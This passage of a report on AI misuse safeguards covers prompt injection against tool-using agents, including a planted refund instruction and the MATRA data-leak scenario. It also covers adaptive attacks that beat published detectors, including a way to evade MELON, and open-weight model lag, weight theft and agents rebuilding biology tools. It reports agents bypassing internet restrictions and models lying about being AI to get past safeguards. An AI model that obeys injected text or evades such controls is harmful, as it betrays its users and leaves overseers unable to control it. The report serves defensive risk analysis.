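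An attacker can also supply the knowledge from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions with short passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use such passages, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text. The researchers add that a person could often directly use any information a search tool can find, so the model may add little. The model may still help if the information is easy to find but hard to understand or apply.

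The ability to use supplied text could be an advantage for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database containing it. A biologist with permission could still get help, while someone who jailbroke the model or stole its parameters would also have to get into the database.

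## Agents that read untrusted content and use tools

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. A chatbot that is attacked this way may give a bad answer, but an agent may send email or change a database, because its tools turn the model's text into actions.

An agent in an office might read web pages, documents, emails, tool descriptions, notes it saved earlier and messages from other agents. All of this text goes to the same model as the user's request, and the model can't reliably distinguish which parts are instructions it should follow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack it found on agents' use of tools to the same flaw, which is that the agent treats whatever a tool returns as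 if it came from someone with authority, though anybody may have written it.

An injection can take effect long after an agent reads it. In a hypothetical example from Chu, someone sends a help-desk agent a PDF containing an instruction in tiny text to remember to approve a certain customer's refunds above $500 without checks. The agent saves this as a note and answers the message normally. Six weeks later, it finds the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The records of both sessions look routine. If several agents share a memory, one compromised agent can plant notes for the rest.

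Attackers may need to plant only a few documents. Chu cites an experiment in which five documents planted in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted over 90% of the answers the attackers targeted.

### From an email to a data leak

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) follows one injection through OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. In the scenario, a developer runs an online booking service alone and gives OpenClaw instructions through the chat app Telegram. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, query the customer database, and read and answer support email.

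A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads them, looks up other customers' records and sends the records out. It can do all this in a single turn, before the developer has seen anything.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | A detector that looks for hidden instructions |
| The model decides what to do | Training to ignore such instructions, or a check of the plan against the user's request |
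| The agent queries the database | Permissions that limit which records it can read |
| The agent sends the records out | Limits on network access, recipients and links |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places checks at similar points and adds a review of the results and a tamper-evident log of every step. It also cites EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft patched in its 365 Copilot assistant. The flaw could have let a specially written email expose a company's data without the user clicking on anything.

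Reliably blocking any one step in the table would stop the attack. But most steps can happen by more than one route, so a measure that blocks only one route leaves the step possible. Hidden instructions can arrive by email or on a web page, and the records can leave by email, in a web request or inside a link.

### Detectors and training against known injections

The most direct defence is to detect injections or teach the model to ignore them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten of them on prompt injection. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

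Those original tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who know the defence and tailor their attacks to it. In one automated method, a language model generated injections, then used the results to improve the best ones. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
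|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors check the text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector checks the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

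With a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

MELON checks for injected instructions by running the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the tool output, because the user's request was different. An attacker who knows this can evade the check by writing an injection that takes effect only in the normal run.

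The detectors failed because many of the successful injections read like routine business messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem.

These success rates are for well-equipped attackers. The automated attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's agent would not see. Such a person could still practise on their own copies of most of the detectors, because only Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. A detector that failed 90% of the time in these tests might still add hours of work for an amateur, and the researchers accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks.

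On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Each participant may not have been able to beat every defence, but an agent that answers public email also faces many possible attackers, and one success may be enough.

Detectors and training do not stop injections that differ enough from the ones their designers expected. When an injection gets through, the agent still has all its tools and permissions.

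### Limiting what an injection can do

A developer can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to private data and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, however well the attacker words the injection. An agent that sorts incoming mail may never need to send anything, but one that answers customers' questions about their bookings needs all three, so its developer can only restrict them.

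Another approach separates untrusted data from control, for instance by having one model plan the actions and another carry them out. If the planning model never reads an incoming email, the email can't add steps to the plan, but it can still supply false facts for the existing steps. An agent told to pay an invoice would follow its plan correctly and send the money to whatever account number the attacker had written on the invoice.

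Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent attacks that use the actions it is still allowed to take. The help-desk agent in Chu's example was allowed to approve refunds, so a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) would not have stopped it from approving the fraudulent one. A spending limit or a human check on large refunds might have prevented this.

The developer also has to find every route an agent could use to reach outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent reached an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to have no live internet access, but it used a network service that the company's restrictions had not fully covered.

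### How MATRA rates the risk

MATRA is a method for deciding which of these measures a particular agent needs. The analyst first lists the harms that would matter to the owner and rates the impact of each as low, moderate or high. For the booking service, Van hamme and colleagues list nine harms and rate eight of them high.

The analyst then draws an attack tree for each harm and rates the likelihood of every route in it. The rating combines how well the attacker's skill matches what the route requires with how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls. For example, a route that requires moderate skill is a moderate match for an unskilled customer. Its likelihood is high if there is no control against it and low if there is an effective one.

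Stealing the customer records has two parts, manipulating the model and getting the data out, and both must succeed. For each part, the analyst takes the most likely route. The likelihood of the whole attack is then the lower of the two results:

likelihood = min(most likely way to manipulate the model, most likely way to get the data out)

A final table combines likelihood and impact into a score from 1 to 9. High likelihood and high impact give 9, while low likelihood and high impact give 3.

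With OpenClaw's default settings, the data theft scores 9. When Van hamme and colleagues put the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access, the score stays at 9 because the tools that send email and chat messages run outside the sandbox. To lower it to 3, the developer also has to restrict who the agent can email and strip its replies of links that carry hidden data. The table shows the chance of success for four ways of getting the data out.

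| Way out | No controls | Sandbox | Sandbox, email restrictions and link removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request from a command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image that the chat app loads by itself | High | High | Low |
| Link that someone has to click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Risk score | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The 3 may be too optimistic. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the agent's job includes answering customers. If customers are on the list of approved recipients, the agent could send the attacker stolen records in an ordinary reply. Letting the agent read only the records of the customer it is answering would help more, because an attacker could then steal much less data by any route.

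None of these set-ups makes the model less likely to be manipulated. The agent is supposed to read customers' emails, so the whole improvement comes from blocking outbound channels.

The best measure also depends on the harm, even for the same database. An injection on a web page could make the agent run a query so large that the booking service stops working. That risk scores 9, and limits on how long a query may run and how many resources it may use reduce the score to 3. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent needs to reach the database to do its job.

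Another of the nine harms can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid ones too. This harm scores 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the score to 3, but the agent can then no longer cancel any bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person approve each change, which would preserve the agent's ability to cancel bookings.

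### The easiest path and the full set

Van hamme and colleagues recommend assessing risk in two ways. The first is a score from 1 to 9 based on the easiest route, which an attacker is likely to try first. The second considers every feasible route, because several routes of similar difficulty can add up to a serious risk even if none stands out. They give no number for the second, but their ratings show how the two can give different results.

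The easiest-path score gives the sandbox no value on its own, since the risk is 9 with or without it. The full set of routes shows that the sandbox closes one of three exits that had a high chance of success. The later improvement also depends on it. If the developer restricted email and removed links but left out the sandbox, the agent could still send the records with a web request, and the score would still be 9. The score falls only when all three measures are in place, so whichever one the developer adds last appears to produce the whole improvement.

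Two measures can even rank in opposite orders under the two views. Suppose three exits work 50%, 45% and 45% of the time, and the developer can take only one measure. One option is to put a small obstacle on the first exit, which would lower its success rate to 45%. The other is to close the second exit completely.

| Measure | Best single exit | At least one of the exits works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% |
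| Small obstacle on the first exit | 45% | 83% |
| Second exit closed | 50% | 73% |

The last column uses the union rule from the section on adding up risks. Adding the small obstacle looks better under the easiest-path view, while closing the second exit looks better under the full view. Which view is more useful depends on whether the attacker can keep sending emails or gets only one try.

MATRA's formula is also rough. If each half of the theft had a 50% chance and the two were independent, the whole attack would succeed 25% of the time, but the formula takes the lower of the two chances and so overestimates it at 50%. It underestimates the risk when there are several moderately likely routes, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings depend on expert judgement, and an analyst can only rate routes that somebody has thought of. So far the researchers have applied the method to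 a single agent working alone.

### Where defences are missing

Chu surveys the whole field for gaps, sorting research by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to do harm. An attack can work immediately, later in the same session or in a later session. The last column of the table below is for gradual drift in the agent's behaviour and triggers that lie dormant in the model. In each cell, the first number is how many papers Chu assigned to it, and the second is how many of Chu's 15 kinds of defence are claimed to cover it.

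| Part of the agent | Immediate | Same session | Later session | Drift or dormant trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 9 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Memory | 8 / 2 | 9 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Tools | 13 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Other agents | 7 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Outside software and suppliers | 8 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
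| Oversight and records | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

Seven of the 28 cells have no defence. Chu counts documented attacks in only three of them, those for tools, other agents and outside software. But the survey also places 19 papers in the three undefended cells for the model itself, including work on hidden triggers that attackers plant in a model's parameters. Six of the seven therefore contain some research.

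Chu claims that defences cluster where researchers have studied attacks most, rather than where the threat is most severe. The table supports the first half of this claim for timing, since immediate attacks have the most papers and the most defences, while drift and dormant triggers have the fewest of both. The pattern is much weaker across the parts of the agent. If each kind of defence is counted once per row, even when it covers several cells, the model itself has only three kinds despite having the most papers (32). Oversight also has three, with the fewest papers (11). These counts are crude, because safety training counts as one kind of defence however much work has gone into it. The survey has no severity scores for individual papers, so the second half of the claim is Chu's judgement.

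One person assigned all the papers to cells. The survey covers only published defences, so companies may be using others, and a filled cell means only that a paper claims its defence works there. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that wait for a later session, so the owner of a help-desk agent can't use them to check whether its memory controls would have caught the note about refunds.

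## Substitutes outside the defended system

An attacker who can't get past a model's defences may be able to use a substitute. Another developer may have released a similar model for anyone to download, or someone may have stolen the defended model's parameters and be running them without the filters. If the attacker wants a specialised scientific tool, a coding agent may be able to build a copy. The value of a developer's safeguards therefore depends partly on how good these substitutes are and how soon they become available.

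### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers combined many benchmark results into one capability score. For each day, they found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and they measured the time since then. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. If its estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

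AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattacks. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a Claude model released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. Safeguards barely slowed the testing. One open model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

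Two other estimates are close to these. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a lag of about 5.7 months, citing a study by Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 (6 under the stricter test) |
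| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

Whether the lag is shrinking or growing is less clear. AISI earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. Epoch's general estimate has grown slightly, from three months.

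The gap between open models and the leading ones can also be much larger on the hardest tasks than an average suggests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and measured how far they got towards a working exploit. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, scored 76.2% on average, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. It may therefore be a long time before an open model can write a new exploit for a well-defended browser, but existing ones may already be capable enough for an attacker who has a foothold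 in a small, badly defended company.

### What restricting GPT-6 Astra buys

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Suppose this restriction works perfectly. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar cyber skills will appear between January and April 2027, and after that an attacker will have little reason to want Astra. The restriction buys time, and the amount is limited by whichever ends first:

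time bought = min(time until someone gets round the restriction, lag of the best substitute)

If a vetted user's account leaks after two months, the restriction has bought two months against whoever gets the account.

The lag could be longer than the estimates. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models* puts the resulting error at almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that some outside services may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in two closed models released in April 2026, and says its lag estimate can't predict whether open models will make the same jump. Restricting a model might also lengthen the lag, because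 other developers couldn't use its answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits.

There are also reasons to expect less time. Interconnects points out that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the software in which people normally run coding agents. Better software can matter more than a better model. The head of technology at Semgrep, a security company, told SC Media that the software accounted for the largest differences in its own tests, although he also said that no open model was close to the best closed ones at producing exploits. And the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, describes tests on simulated company networks by the firm Vals. An open DeepSeek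 model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, so limiting OpenAI's model to trusted partners withheld rather little capability, on those tasks at least.

An attacker doesn't always need a model as good as Astra. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. The published fix shows where the flaw is, so the attacker doesn't have to find one, which is harder. By October 2026, the lag in open models' capabilities no longer protected against this kind of attack.

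The value of a four- or seven-month delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose that companies with early access to a restricted model find and fix 15% of their remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed 48% after four months and 68% after seven, so when an equally capable open model arrives, its users will face a much harder target. Defenders have fewer opportunities of this kind against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be quickly patched like software. Delaying access to those weapons mostly prevents the attacks that would have happened during the delay, unless governments use the time to improve DNA screening or stockpile treatments.

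### Stolen parameters

Someone who steals a model's parameters doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up, and they escape the provider's filters and monitoring. But they need enough computing power to run the model, and its lead is temporary. If open models are six months behind, a copy stolen on release day stays ahead of them for about six months, after which the thief has to steal a newer model to keep that lead.

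Strong filters can make stealing a model more attractive. Suppose a criminal group wants a model to do 1,000 forbidden jobs. If each job costs $100 in effort and replacement accounts, prompting costs $100,000. If better filters raise the cost to $2,000 a job, the total becomes $2 million, and theft is cheaper if the group can steal and run the model for $1 million. A group that wants only ten jobs would still prompt, at a total cost of $20,000. So filters push attackers towards theft mainly when they want heavy use of the model and have the means to break in. If a free model is nearly as good, neither prompting nor theft may be worth the trouble.

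The usual scale for judging who could manage a theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They catalogued 38 ways to steal parameters and defined five levels of security, each by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
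| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would probably take help from governments.

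Developers don't claim to stop everyone on this list. The protections Anthropic announced in 2025, which cover criminal groups but not state programmes aimed at the company, correspond roughly to the third level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended about the second level for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research. According to the framework, one company's security does much less good if the rest of the field doesn't match it.

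Biology filters mainly stop novices, who can't steal a frontier model, so theft is not a substitute for them. A state can steal one, and it probably has more to gain from a model like Astra, whose restricted skills are useful for espionage, than from advice on weapons. Novices would benefit if a thief published or sold the copy. Publication would turn the closed model into an open one, cutting the lag between closed and open models from several months to zero. A developer that adds filters without improving its security is therefore relying on thieves not to publish or sell the model.

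### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Some of these tools could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen, so developers may adopt managed access, which means withholding the code and parameters and giving access only to approved users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks on users to each tool's risk level, and argues that managed access also lets developers oversee how people use the tool. An attacker who can rebuild the tool avoids both the checks and the oversight.

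*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could do the rebuilding. The team, from AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, chose three published tools. One was a commercial molecule-design program whose code is secret. The others were ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, and RFdiffusion3, a much more complex tool for designing protein structures. Each agent worked for 12 hours on a single graphics chip, without internet access. It received the tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers then compared the agent's tool with the original on one measure of performance.

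The table shows the average over three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

| Model running the agent | Secret molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | not valid |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but two open-weight models did it, so people could still get the capability even if hosted models refused.

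No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but nearly all its designs were copies of known proteins, because it had built a lookup table instead of a design tool. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, but their designs almost entirely lacked a structural element found in 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100 designs. Twelve hours may have been too short. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's own training code for 12 hours, without adapting it to the shorter time, it scored zero.

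The high scores on the other tools also call for caution. The molecule tool's score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, which did not measure whether the molecules would be useful. An agent told to maximise one score may beat the original tool on that score but be worse in every other way. The models may also have recalled ProteinMPNN from their training, since its code has been public for years. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 at the molecule tool.

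Holding back details made little difference. Reading the whole paper instead of the abstract raised the average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% but had no clear benefit on the other tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't by itself give a developer control over what a tool can do.

But they gave the agents the training data, which may be the hardest part to obtain. In the article on coding agents cited earlier, GovAI estimates that AlphaFold 2, a tool for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The database it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. Agents that write excellent code save an attacker only the smaller of these sums. If the data for a dangerous capability is already public, managed access to the tool may soon give little protection.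 If the data isn't public, restricting it could help prevent people from building new copies of the tool.

GovAI also tried altering an existing tool. An AI engineer with no background in biology used the coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The altered model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on. Its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), though the test set was small and the training had not finished. A biologist had earlier needed several weeks for similar work, but did not have some published code that the engineer could use. The case suggests that agents make this work easier but doesn't show by how much, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice.

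A developer could try to stop agents from operating the tools. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), investigated building safeguards into the software to block AI agents. The safeguards didn't work, largely because several leading models got past them by hiding or lying about being AI systems. Checking a person's identity before granting access doesn't depend on an agent's honesty, though an approved user could still let an agent use the tool.

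Combining an agent with a biological tool also makes safety testing harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in a July 2026 brief that the two together may have capabilities that testers would miss by examining either alone. A company that tests only whether its chatbot gives dangerous answers would have found nothing wrong with an agent that retrains someone else's tool.

### When a free substitute makes a safeguard pointless

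A safeguard prevents almost no harm if the attackers it blocks can get the same help elsewhere for free. The best-known version of this argument is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which responds to claims that open-weight models are dangerous because people could use them to do harm. People could use a search engine for many of the same things, so the paper argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

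In the framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first specifies the threat, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and how well current defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps, and that the research was not good enough to determine how much risk open models added.

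GovAI uses the same reasoning to justify publishing its experiment. It thinks the actual misuse risk of the altered Evo 2 is probably low because other public models already outperform it at predicting the harmful functions of viruses. This reasoning is sensible for deciding whether to publish one article but works less well as a rule for a whole industry.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. If both models have filters, attackers cause 10 units of harm. If either has none, attackers use that one and cause 100. When neither has filters, each company's marginal risk is zero, because attackers would switch to the other model if it added them. Yet together the companies are responsible for 90 units of harm that they could have prevented. Marginal-risk reasoning gives each company a reason to keep its filters when both have them, since dropping them would add 90 units, but no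 reason to add filters when neither does. With ten companies, one model without filters is enough to raise the harm to 100.

The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, 20 releases in a row can each pass the test and together raise the risk to 2.65 times its original level. Anthropic prevents this by using the tools available in 2023 as its baseline, which stays the same when a rival releases a riskier model.

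A defender of marginal risk can reply that the arithmetic is still correct. A filter that achieves nothing wastes money and refuses some legitimate users, whoever is to blame for the situation. The money would do more good if spent on DNA screening, which also covers the rival's model. This reply is right about where a company should spend its next dollar, but it doesn't settle what a company owes the public or what a regulator should require. A regulator can make every company add filters at once and gain the whole 90 units, which no company can do alone.

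The argument also holds only if the substitute is equally capable, free and permanently available, and most substitutes are not all three. An open model that is six months behind is not equal at the frontier. A rival's hosted model may be equal today, but the rival could add filters next month, and a company that had already dropped its own filters would then be the one causing the harm. An open-weight release is permanent, so whoever first releases a dangerous capability with open weights also destroys most of the value of everyone else's safeguards against it. A fair calculation would count that loss against the first release instead of taking it as given when judging the next one.

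### What developers do when a rival has no safeguards

Several companies' safety policies account for this problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

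The check on overall risk is easy to pass once an equal substitute is available, because nothing the company does then changes the total much. The promise to stay ahead of the rival is a stronger limit, but it still allows a gradual decline if two companies both adopt it, because each can weaken its safeguards almost as far as the other has.

Meta's February 2025 framework went further by reserving its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what attackers could already get would not qualify. Anthropic used to say that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without protections, and that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development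 when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Government reviews could close some of this gap by treating all releases alike, but so far the American one doesn't seem to. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. There are arguments for treating open models gently. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive says that tools which stop one attack can stop millions more. But a review of closed models alone covers only releases that a developer can still restrict or withdraw, and it misses the open models that limit how much those restrictions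 can achieve.

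## How to write a residual-risk account

A developer that has tested its own filters and looked at rival models still has to combine the results into one document that somebody can use to make a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a procedure for this, written for federal computer systems, in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The guide defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". That includes risk from routes the measures don't touch, so a test of a biology filter can measure only part of the residual risk.

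### The steps

Adapted to attack routes, the procedure looks like this:

1. Name the harm, the groups of attackers and the period. "Serious biological harm caused by novices over the next year" is something an analyst can estimate, and "misuse" isn't.
2. List the routes to that harm, including substitutes outside the system. NIST warns that the starting point can hide some risks, so it helps to make the list twice, once by asking what each attacker could do and once by working backwards from the harm.
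3. For each route and each group, estimate the cost, the chance of success and the chance of detection, both before and after the measure.
4. Allow for blocked attackers who switch, using the net-effect formula from the section on displacement.
5. Add up the harm across routes and groups.
6. Give the total as a range, and say which estimates are guesses.
7. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk and the date on which they will look at it again.

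NIST gives no fixed formula for the third step. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone tries a route and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. NIST lets an organisation use the higher figure, the lower figure, a weighted average, or one of the two regardless of which is higher, provided it says which rule it used. (MATRA, the method for agents described earlier, also uses the lower of two ratings.) The answer could be anything from 10% to 60%. If the figures are real probabilities, the analyst should multiply them and get 6%, because the other rules make sense only for rough scores.

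NIST notes that blocked attackers can change their route, target or timing, or add resources until they get through. A provider that looks only for people switching to fine-tuning would miss someone who waits a month for the next public jailbreak or buys 50 more accounts.

The fifth step goes wrong if the analyst reports only the worst single risk. Several moderate risks can add up, and NIST points out that a single moderate risk can too if it occurs repeatedly.

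If an assessor has identified no weakness that an attack could exploit, NIST rates the attack as very unlikely to cause harm and lets the assessor set it aside until the next assessment. This rule is reasonable after a thorough search for weaknesses, but it is easy to misuse because an attack gets the same low rating if nobody has looked.

In a federal agency, a senior official has to explicitly accept the remaining risk, including the risk to individuals, other organisations and the country. An AI company's executives can do the same, but most of the people who would suffer from a biological attack have no say in the decision. The company therefore has good reason to publish the account, or at least to show it to someone outside the company.

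### An account for the provider

The provider with 900 novices and 100 skilled attackers can now fill in its account. This version uses the case where the downloadable substitute takes 5 hours, and adds an untested fine-tuning interface. As before, people with enough time for a route always get help, and harm means the expected number of serious harms.

| Route and attackers | Time needed before | Time needed after | Can the provider see it? | Harm before | Harm after |
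|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, novices | 10 minutes | 7 hours | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Prompting, skilled attackers | 10 minutes | 7 hours | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Downloadable substitute | 5 hours | 5 hours | No | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning interface | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | 0 | 0 to 9 |
| Total | | | | 19 | 10 to 19 |

The interface adds nothing before the measure because everyone can jailbreak the model in ten minutes and has no reason to fine-tune it. Afterwards its importance depends on how many novices could use it within their 2 hours. The skilled attackers don't affect this row, since they already get all the help they want by prompting. If a fine-tuned copy is as useful as a jailbroken one, the total changes like this:

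| Share of novices who can use the interface | Harm through the interface | Total | Fall from 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10.9 | 43% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 14.5 | 24% |
| 100% | 9 | 19 | 0% |

NIST describes two extreme ways to handle a threat like this. Assuming the worst gives 19, while assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely gives 10. Both assumptions are permitted, but the filters would have done nothing under the first and roughly halved the risk under the second.

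A small test would narrow the range a lot. Suppose the provider pays 20 people who resemble its novices to try the interface for 2 hours each, and all of them fail. The provider can then be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of novices would succeed, so the total would be at most about 11.3. Another month of jailbreak testing would not reduce the uncertainty in this row.

Other untested routes are open to attackers whom the table doesn't count, such as a spy agency that steals the parameters. If those attackers cause 5 expected harms with or without the filters, the total falls from 24 to 15 when nobody uses the interface. The filters still prevent 9 harms, but that is a 38% reduction instead of 47%, and the person who accepts the remaining risk is accepting 15 expected harms instead of 10.

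### From testers' hours to added harm

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, whose risk formula appeared in the section on adding up risks, shows how a developer might properly fill in the row for prompting. Experts first write requests that someone trying to cause the harm would make along the way. Paid testers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer) and plots how many requests each tester had fulfilled after each hour of work.

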